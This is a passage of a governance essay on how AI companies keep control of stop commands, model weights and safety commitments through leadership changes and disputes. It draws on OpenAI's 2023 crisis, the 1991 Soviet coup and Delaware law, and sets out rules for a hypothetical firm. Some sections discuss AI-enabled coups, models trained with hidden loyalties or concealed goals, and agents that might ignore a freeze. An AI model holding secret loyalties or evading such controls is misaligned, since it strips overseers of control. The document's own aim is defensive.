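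g(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17).

The secret is still 11, but the three shares are now 16, 4 and 9. The successor gets the 9. If the former holder combines the old share, 3, with the first holder's new share, 16, they get a slope of 2 and a secret of 14, which is wrong. Each remaining holder can update their share by adding 2x to it, so nobody has to assemble the secret to make the change.

However, two old shares can still be combined to recover the secret. The remaining holders must destroy their old shares, so that fewer than *k* survive from any earlier set. If the company can't be sure of that, it has to change the secret and make the old one useless, by cancelling the old password or re-encrypting the weights with a new key. It also has to re-encrypt old backups, or the old key will still open them.

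The root key's managers follow both practices. When two recovery holders left in April 2024, IANA replaced them and issued new cards. A safe's combination must change whenever someone who knows it is replaced. If anyone loses track of a package of key material in transit between sites, IANA treats the key inside as compromised and never puts it into use.

### Sealed emergency credentials

A broken login system can lock people out even when all the credential holders are available. Many companies prepare for this with a "break-glass" account, which has its own password and security key and doesn't use the normal sign-in system. Staff seal the password and key in a numbered bag that shows if anyone has opened it, and keep the bag in a safe.

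The seal can reveal a theft but not prevent it. Davies says the root key's protections are mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key once it knows that somebody has taken it. The same reasoning applies to a stop credential. If someone misuses it, the company notices at once, restarts its agents and changes the password. The reasoning doesn't apply to model weights, because the thief still has a copy after the theft is discovered. A sealed bag should therefore contain only credentials that can stop jobs and do nothing else.

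The bags should be in at least two places, behind different locks, because a safe can jam, as one did in 2020. Any use of the account should alert people at both sites and someone outside management. Staff also need to test the contents, because a stored password can expire.

### Removing a leader's access

The root key's managers could leave the old key valid for three months because they had no reason to distrust it. A board that dismisses its head of security can't safely leave that person's access in place for that long. But if it cancels the old access before the new access works, it may lock itself out of its own systems.

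The way to avoid this is for the successor to have a working account all along. On the day of the removal, the staff then only have to take access away:

1. Before the announcement, the successor signs in with each credential and carries out a harmless task.
2. When the decision takes effect, two people together disable the leader's accounts, end any sessions still open and cancel the leader's security keys.
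3. They change every shared password and safe combination that the leader knew.
4. The remaining holders of any divided key issue new shares.

Ending open sessions is easy to forget. Disabling an account often blocks new sign-ins but doesn't disconnect a laptop that is already signed in, which can stay connected for days. Long-lived access codes that the leader created for programs may also keep working after the account is gone.

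It's better to disable an account than to delete it. Automatic jobs sometimes run under the account of the person who set them up, and if one of those jobs monitors the AI agents, deleting the account would stop the monitoring. Disabling is also easy to reverse, which matters because a dismissed leader can return within days, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI in 2023. The login system should refuse any change that would leave fewer than two working administrators, so that neither a mistake nor a hostile insider can lock everyone else out.

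When a credential holder dies, the company must take the same steps less urgently, though a stranger may have their phone. If a holder falls ill, the company can suspend their accounts and restore them once the board's conditions for a return are met.

### Wexcombe's keys

| Credential | Ordinary use | If the usual people are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Each person entitled to give a stop order has a separate login | A sealed stop-only credential at each site |
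| Model weights | Any two of eight trained engineers, one asking and one approving | An administrator appoints new engineers to the pool |
| Signing keys | Any two of the same eight engineers | Encrypted backups at both sites, which the recovery key opens |
| Administrator account | The head of security or the deputy, with separate logins | The recovery key, which any three of five holders can rebuild |

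The five holders are the head of security and head of computing at headquarters, the deputy head of security and operations manager at the second site, and the committee chair, who works at neither. If Wexcombe loses either site, the remaining holders can still rebuild the key, but the holders at one site can't rebuild it alone. Using the key alerts every director. The key restores access but doesn't give anyone the right to restart or release a model.

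Four of the five holders work in security or operations, so a mass resignation could still leave the chair with only one share, which is useless on its own. In case that happens, the chair keeps signed documents that prove to the cloud provider who may represent the company. Recovering the account that way could take days, but the sealed stop credentials would still work in the meantime.

Every six months each holder uses their share in a test that doesn't reveal the real key, and Wexcombe separately rehearses a full recovery. Suppose the head of security dies on a Tuesday. The deputy, who already has a working account, disables the dead colleague's login within the hour and leaves the automatic jobs running. On Thursday the four remaining holders issue five new shares, giving the fifth to a newly trained engineer at headquarters, and destroy their old ones. The dead colleague's old share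 may still be in a drawer at home, but it can no longer be used to recover the key.

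## Handling a transition whose legitimacy is disputed

When Wexcombe's head of security dies, everyone agrees that the post is empty and that the deputy should take over. But a dismissed chief executive may insist that the dismissal was invalid, and staff could face conflicting orders for months before a court decides.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board governed all of OpenAI, including the commercial company in which Microsoft had invested. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

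On Friday 17 November, the other four directors voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive immediately. The board expected a "seamless transition". It removed Brockman as chair and wanted him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who had known about the plan (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

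By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring Altman back, and Murati supported his return. On Sunday, Altman posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass to OpenAI's office, which he promised never to wear again (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

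Microsoft said on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. By that evening, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. The letter mentioned Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for everyone.

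Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Murati went back to her old job. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined a new board with D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the review and the trial added

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, but published only a summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had rushed, had not warned important stakeholders, and had not investigated fully or let Altman respond (OpenAI). According to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024), the old board had not realised that the dismissal would "destabilize" the company.

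Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety (OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). The directors who received the review held their seats because of the settlement that brought Altman back, so it would help to see the full report.

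More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to trial, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors (RTÉ). In his report, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Newsday). McCauley said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

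This testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding about product safety. A board can worry that it no longer gets reliable information, and therefore can't oversee safety, without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

Murati testified that Altman had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), although she had supported his return in 2023. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

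The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The trial therefore produced sworn accounts of the dismissal from the participants but did not determine whose account is right.

### Why the legal right was not enough

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep the support of the staff or the investors, and it didn't control the computers. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, built its supercomputers and held a licence to its technology. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's people (The American Bazaar). An employee who followed Altman there could expect a salary, familiar colleagues and enough computing power to continue their work.

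Money probably mattered too. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

The directors also gave people little reason to support them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get a clear explanation and called the episode "amateur city" (Courthouse News). McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever said he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

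OpenAI's case alone doesn't show that a board can never remove a popular founder. The directors might have succeeded if they had chosen an interim leader who agreed with the decision, given senior staff specific reasons on the first day, and known what Microsoft would do, though they might have failed anyway.

Outsiders gained influence over the new board as well. Altman and his colleagues asked Nadella about possible directors, and he objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI later appointed someone he had suggested (GeekWire). Nadella said the board was free to ignore him, but a safety board that needs a supplier's goodwill to survive is less independent than its charter implies.

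### Who controlled the models that week

Much less is known about who controlled OpenAI's systems. The company kept serving customers, and Nadella testified that he had tried to reassure Microsoft's customers about continuity. On 21 November, with Altman's position still unsettled, OpenAI opened voice conversations in ChatGPT to free users. It is not publicly known who approved the release. It was a small release, but it shows that a company can widen access to a product while its leadership is still in dispute.

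It is also not publicly known who held the administrator accounts, who had access to the model weights, or whether anyone disabled Altman's and Brockman's logins. The visitor's pass suggests that Altman had lost his ordinary access to the building, but it doesn't show whether he had lost access to his cloud accounts. There is no public evidence that either side tried to seize or stop a model.

If Altman had ordered a release and Shear had forbidden it, an engineer would have had no published rule to consult. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework the following month.

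### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they announced that he was too ill to govern. The officers with him included a team that looked after his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the evidence these officers later gave to prosecutors.

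At 4:32 p.m., the officers on duty lost every line except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, where the operator blamed a breakdown. One of the plotters, General Valentin Varennikov, told the senior officer that the equipment should stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the president's link heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he guessed the truth because the radio had announced the coup that morning. His superiors ordered the terminal back to Moscow, and it arrived with its memory erased.

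Under the Soviet succession rules, the vice president should have received a working terminal if the president died or lost his post. Vice President Gennady Yanaev claimed Gorbachev's office, but Tsypkin found no evidence that he received one. Technicians also switched off the terminals of the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters.

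The Soviet foreign minister insisted afterwards that the missiles had stayed under the control of "competent bodies" (Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*, 1991). Several American experts and a leading Soviet scientist thought the system had been at risk (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Sam Nunn, a US senator, asked Gorbachev about it two weeks later and was not convinced by his answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

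The officers switched off everyone's terminals, so they didn't have to decide who was president. They were also able to wait, because the coup collapsed within three days and nobody attacked the Soviet Union in the meantime. Tsypkin reports that the general staff could still have retaliated without a president.

The KGB, which ran Gorbachev's telephone lines, isolated him by cutting them rather than by stealing his codes. A plotter at Wexcombe could similarly block both of the chief executive's channels for ten minutes, and stop authority would then pass to the next person on the list. This is another reason for the timer to transfer only the power to stop things.

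### General Milley in January 2021

Two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would prevent President Trump from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley then called in senior officers to review the launch procedure. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* (2021), he told the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone told them, said that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood.

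By law, the chairman advises the president and commands no forces. Milley told a Senate committee in September 2021 that he knew he was not in the chain of command, but that official instructions put him in the chain of *communication* so that he could advise the president before a launch. He had told Pelosi that he wasn't qualified to judge Trump's mental health, and he had informed the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, of her call. On this account, he only reminded people of existing rules.

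Milley's critics thought he had given himself a veto. Republican senator Marco Rubio called for his dismissal. Alexander Vindman, a retired army officer who had testified against Trump in the first impeachment inquiry, wrote that Milley should resign if the reports were true, because he would have violated civilian control. The critics were also troubled by two calls in which Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not attack. Milley said he had coordinated the calls with civilian officials, but Miller said he had not authorised the one made while he himself was in office.

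The defence is strong if Milley asked only for the usual consultation, but much weaker if the officers understood that they should refuse a lawful order until he agreed. An unelected general who can block a president he distrusts could also block one who is behaving well. The accounts of the meeting don't settle which of these happened, and Trump never gave an order that would have tested how the officers understood Milley.

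An engineer at an AI company should not have to improvise a check like this during a crisis. If the company wants a second person to confirm a release, it should give that person the power in writing before anyone knows whom it will restrain.

### How Delaware courts decide who is in charge

Section 225 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the state's Court of Chancery decide whether a company validly appointed or removed a director or officer. If two people claim the same office, the court can decide which of them holds it. Any shareholder or director can bring the case, and so can an officer whose title is disputed.

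According to *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* (McNally, 2017), such a case can reach trial in 90 days or less. That is fast for a lawsuit, but OpenAI's dispute lasted five days.

The court also won't normally decide whether someone breached their duties unless it has to do so to determine who holds office (Fox Rothschild's *Disputes over Board Composition or Officer Position*). A judge could therefore uphold the Wexcombe board's dismissal of its chief executive without considering whether the next model is safe.

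The case of Eldon Klaassen, founder of the Texas software company Allegro, shows how slow even this procedure can be. His fellow directors dismissed him as chief executive in November 2012. They gave him no warning because he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. He sued in June 2013, and the trial court ruled against him 128 days later. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in March 2014 in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014). It held that a board need not announce the agenda of a regular meeting in advance. It also held that Klaassen had lost the right to contest his removal because he had spent months acting as though he accepted it, for example by joining board committees.

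Allegro's board lawfully kept its plans secret, but WilmerHale criticized OpenAI's board for, among other things, a similar lack of notice. A board can reasonably keep its plans from a leader who could copy the model weights, as long as it prepares a full explanation for everyone else.

While a case is pending, the court can issue a status quo order, which stops whoever is running the company from taking major steps. Noble (2014) wrote in *Numoda Corporation v. Numoda Technologies, Inc.* that judges issue these orders "frequently, if not routinely" in section 225 cases. In that dispute, Noble restricted acts outside the ordinary course of business and specifically mentioned disposing of intellectual property. Without such an order, someone could take an irreversible step and then turn out not to hold the office, a risk that Will (2024) also considered in *Isaac Soleimani v. Andre Hakkak*.

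The parties can still dispute what a standstill order allows. In a fight over a bank's parent company, McCormick (2023), in *Park G.P., Inc. et al. v. CCSB Financial Corp*, allowed the directors to hire new lawyers but not to replace most of the bank's board. Some orders permit an extraordinary act after seven days' notice, which gives the other side time to object in court (Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Provides Guidelines On Stantdstill Orders*).

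Sometimes the board itself is split. In 2022, the eight directors of Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, divided four against four, and the chief executive's group issued a press release in the company's name. Will (2022), in *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc*, ordered the company to stay neutral. Neither group could use the company's name or money against the other without the board's approval, though everyone could still speak for themselves.

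"Ordinary course of business" is a dangerous test for an AI company. Wexcombe releases models, retrains them and copies their weights between computers as part of its normal work, so a judge who knew little about AI might let all of this continue. The company should list in advance the acts that should be frozen during a dispute and ask the court to adopt the list.

### Wexcombe's rule for a dispute

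Wexcombe's rule applies when two people claim the same office in writing, or when a director or a dismissed officer challenges a removal. The board's most recent recorded vote determines who runs ordinary business. For anything that affects a model, staff follow the table.

| Act | During the dispute | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model or agent | Allowed | Either claimant, and everyone who could do so before |
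| Monitoring, keeping logs and reporting incidents | Must continue | The usual staff |
| Fixing a security hole or cancelling a stolen login | Allowed | Two security staff together, who tell both claimants |
| Serving existing customers with the existing model | Allowed | The usual staff |
| Restarting a system exactly as it was | Allowed after the usual checks | The people who normally approve restarts, or an acting holder the board chooses; neither claimant |
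| Releasing a model or widening access | Suspended | Both claimants and the head of safety together, or the court |
| Copying weights to a new place | Suspended | The same |
| Changing safety rules, monitoring or the model's own instructions | Suspended | The same |
| Dismissing anyone who tests, monitors or can stop a model | Suspended | The same |

When two people claim to be chief executive, engineers follow a stop order from either claimant but not a release order from only one. This means they don't have to work out who the rightful chief executive is. Either claimant can give orders by telephoning the engineers on duty, without a login, so Wexcombe can suspend both claimants' access to the weights and the administrator account.

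Because a dismissed leader might shut down the main product out of spite, the fifth row lets an acting holder restart it without the claimants' consent. If the board is evenly split and can't choose an acting holder, the product stays off until a court rules, and essential customers use the older version.

Someone could also invent a dispute to delay a release. Wexcombe limits this by ending the freeze after 14 days unless a claimant has gone to court. This deadline also prevents a claimant from waiting seven months, as Klaassen did. The freeze still favours whoever wants to delay, but that seems acceptable because a late release usually does less harm than a wrongful one.

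### What developers tell their models

An AI agent may receive orders from both sides, and it could carry out thousands of steps before anyone noticed which side it had followed. Developers now publish documents that describe whose instructions their models should follow.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the final say on safety to the company's "official processes" for making decisions. Anyone at Anthropic who bypasses those processes, however senior, lacks that authority. Anthropic bases this on current laws and norms, which make it responsible for the model, rather than on any claim to special wisdom.

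Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist a shutdown. The constitution also forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power over society.

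A model that withdraws its help when its overseers seem compromised fits well with a freeze, because a passive model does little harm whichever side turns out to be right. However, the two sides may disagree about the official process itself, and someone could use a forged story about a coup to make the model withdraw its help.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by where they come from. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then instructions from the system, then the product's developer, then the user. A user who merely claims to work for OpenAI gains no extra authority. This protects well against impostors, but the ranking doesn't determine which of two rival executives may change the top-level rules.

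Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before applying it from 2027. The rule against getting around the rules would help in a dispute, but the principle of human control is a poor guide when the people involved want opposite things.

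Wexcombe tells its agents to accept any stop and to start nothing new when they learn of a leadership dispute. In case they disobey, the computers that store the weights block frozen actions even if an agent or a claimant requests them, and either site can cut off an agent that ignores the freeze.

### Seizing power with AI

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of check. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate, but a leader with enough capable AI systems might not need them.

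Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model, which might then spread it to later models or to military systems that use them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons design and strategy. Heads of AI companies or of government could do any of these. The co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the strongest systems.

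Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change than such scenarios assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that institutions take decades to adopt new technology and that people will keep control of the important decisions. If they are right, a leader couldn't replace a whole army or civil service with AI before others had time to react. Their argument is less reassuring about a single AI company, which can adopt its own systems much faster than a government can.

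The remedies also have drawbacks. A model that judges whether its overseers are legitimate may judge wrongly and refuse a lawful order, including one that would make it safer. Giving more people access to the strongest systems makes it harder for one group to monopolize them, but it also makes the systems easier to steal.

Auditing for hidden loyalties looks promising but unproven. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A loyalty that a skilled insider had worked hard to hide could be harder to find.

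Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how the technology might work. Wexcombe still has reason to protect the model's instructions as carefully as its weights. Two people must approve any change to the instructions, and the board's safety committee keeps a signed copy that management can't alter. After a dispute, outside auditors with access to the weights and training records compare the running model with that copy before anyone lifts the freeze.

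## Making safety commitments outlast the people who made them

At Wexcombe, an acting chief executive inherits every existing safety commitment, and a freeze protects them while two people claim the office. But the chief executive who made the commitments, or the next permanent one, could still cancel them all. At AI companies, the people who made a promise have weakened it at least as often as their successors have.

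### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost any large experiment.

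*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* estimate that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The pledge was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined it, and OpenAI could have argued for years that it was keeping its word. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not strictly for the team, and expected other teams to contribute.

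Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Leike resigned the same week and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it was moving them into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate from it.

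Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Together, these accounts suggest that competition for chips started the shortage and Sutskever's absence made it worse. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it failed to keep it. The shortage may have caused some of the turnover, since Leike gave it as one of his complaints when he resigned.

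### The later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified in 2026 that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. The Mendocino Voice reported that she had watched OpenAI move from research towards products, and that she thought the directors who arrived after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. She also dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but Kahn had reported it that May, within days of it happening.

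OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and disbanded it less than a year and a half later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026) covered the closure on 12 February in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Achiam was still at the company, so the loss of a leader doesn't explain the closure.

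Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). One executive would run both, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). It isn't clear whether Heidecke's departure prompted the merger or resulted from it.

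OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened next to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August in statements to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). It said that research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

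Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now studies AI systems that improve themselves. This puts risk assessors in the same teams as engineers who can act on their warnings, but makes it harder for an outsider or a new chief executive to find the person responsible for the whole assessment.

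In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision. Still, the company acted on the threshold within weeks of reorganising the people who assessed it, so a safety commitment can survive a change of team.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

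Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised its promises since then under the same chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officer responsible for the policy did change in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, but both are co-founders.

Some revisions were modest. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 revision went further. Until then, Anthropic's policy had been to pause work on a model it considered dangerous. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that the company would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. They attribute the change to competition.

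OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In both cases, the company made its promise depend partly on what its rivals did, even though its leader had not changed.

Commercial pressure can therefore weaken a commitment by itself. Losing a leader seems to matter most when that person was the commitment's main defender, as Sutskever was. The causes of OpenAI's other reorganisations are less clear. Commercial motives are plausible, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". But people were also leaving for their own reasons, and outsiders cannot know what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed.

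A rule that binds only successors would have prevented almost none of this. The commitment has to bind the current leaders too.

### A change of president

Governments provide a clearer example of a successor undoing a promise. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters as well.

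President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and the reporting duties ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 requiring companies to report every quarter, but never finalized it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to propose the repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. The 1950 law is still in force, so a later president could try to restore the duties.

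The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government, continued in a different form. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It now focuses on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, on assessing foreign AI systems, and on opposing foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, and in September 2025 both said that work had continued. The voluntary tests outlasted the compulsory reports, probably because the new leaders still wanted the tests.

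### Six ways to bind a successor

The table ranks six methods from weakest to strongest. The speeds are rough estimates for a US company.

| Method | Who can undo it | How fast | Notice | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management, sometimes with the board's approval | A day | None, unless the policy or a law requires it | Usually nobody; in California, the attorney general |
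| Board resolution | A later majority of the board | A day, if every director signs | To directors only | Shareholders, with little chance of winning |
| Charter clause | The board and the shareholders together | Days if a few people hold the votes, weeks if not | At least ten days before a shareholder meeting | Shareholders, sometimes only large ones |
| Trust, as at Anthropic | Trustees with shareholders, or a large enough majority of shareholders alone | Probably weeks | Undisclosed | The company, and large long-standing shareholders |
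| Agreement with an attorney general | The company and the attorney general together | Weeks to months | None guaranteed to the public | The attorney general |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the governor or president; Congress can also override a state law | Months to years | Public debate | Usually the attorney general |

An executive order belongs near the top of this table, among the weakest methods, even though a president issues it. A method's strength depends on how many people must agree to undo it, and a president can revoke an executive order alone.

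Charter clauses are often weaker than they look. OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not profits, when making safety and security decisions. But as Fried and Reiter explain, Delaware law gives the public no right to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting the public benefit. While OpenAI remains unlisted, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue over how the directors balance that benefit against profit. The clause therefore protects directors who want to put safety first, but does little to make other directors do so.

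An agreement with an attorney general, such as the 2025 memorandum that lets OpenAI's safety committee halt releases, gives someone outside the company the power to enforce it. But attorneys general in California and Delaware are elected, and a successor may care less about AI or agree to different terms. Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that OpenAI might ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

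Statutes are the hardest of the six to undo, and the only ones that can also bind a company's competitors. This matters because competition explains much of the weakening of safety commitments so far. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, uses the history of earlier transformative technologies to argue that outside regulation remains essential, and warns against letting companies undermine it.

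### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the first and last methods in the table. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A new chief executive could therefore relax a rule up to 30 days before disclosing the change.

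New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The bill that the legislature passed in 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

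The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing succession. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who oversees serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who checks it independently. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is roughly what the Superalignment team lacked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

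None of these four sets of rules expressly requires a succession plan. California's law requires "internal governance practices" to carry out the framework, and an Illinois auditor could reasonably ask who replaces the head of safety. But a company that named one person responsible for each risk, and no alternates, would probably still comply with all four. British financial regulators go further by requiring banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that a new senior manager receives the information needed to do the job, which in practice often means a written handover from the predecessor. Lawmakers could copy that rule for AI companies with little added burden.

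### The argument from Ben & Jerry's

Trusts and foundations try to solve the succession problem by giving a commitment permanent guardians, who choose their own replacements and don't answer to investors. The usual criticism of such guardians is that they will do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all want profit. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", both harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended.

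When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the ice-cream maker's social mission and choose its own members. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because they considered sales in the occupied territories contrary to the mission.

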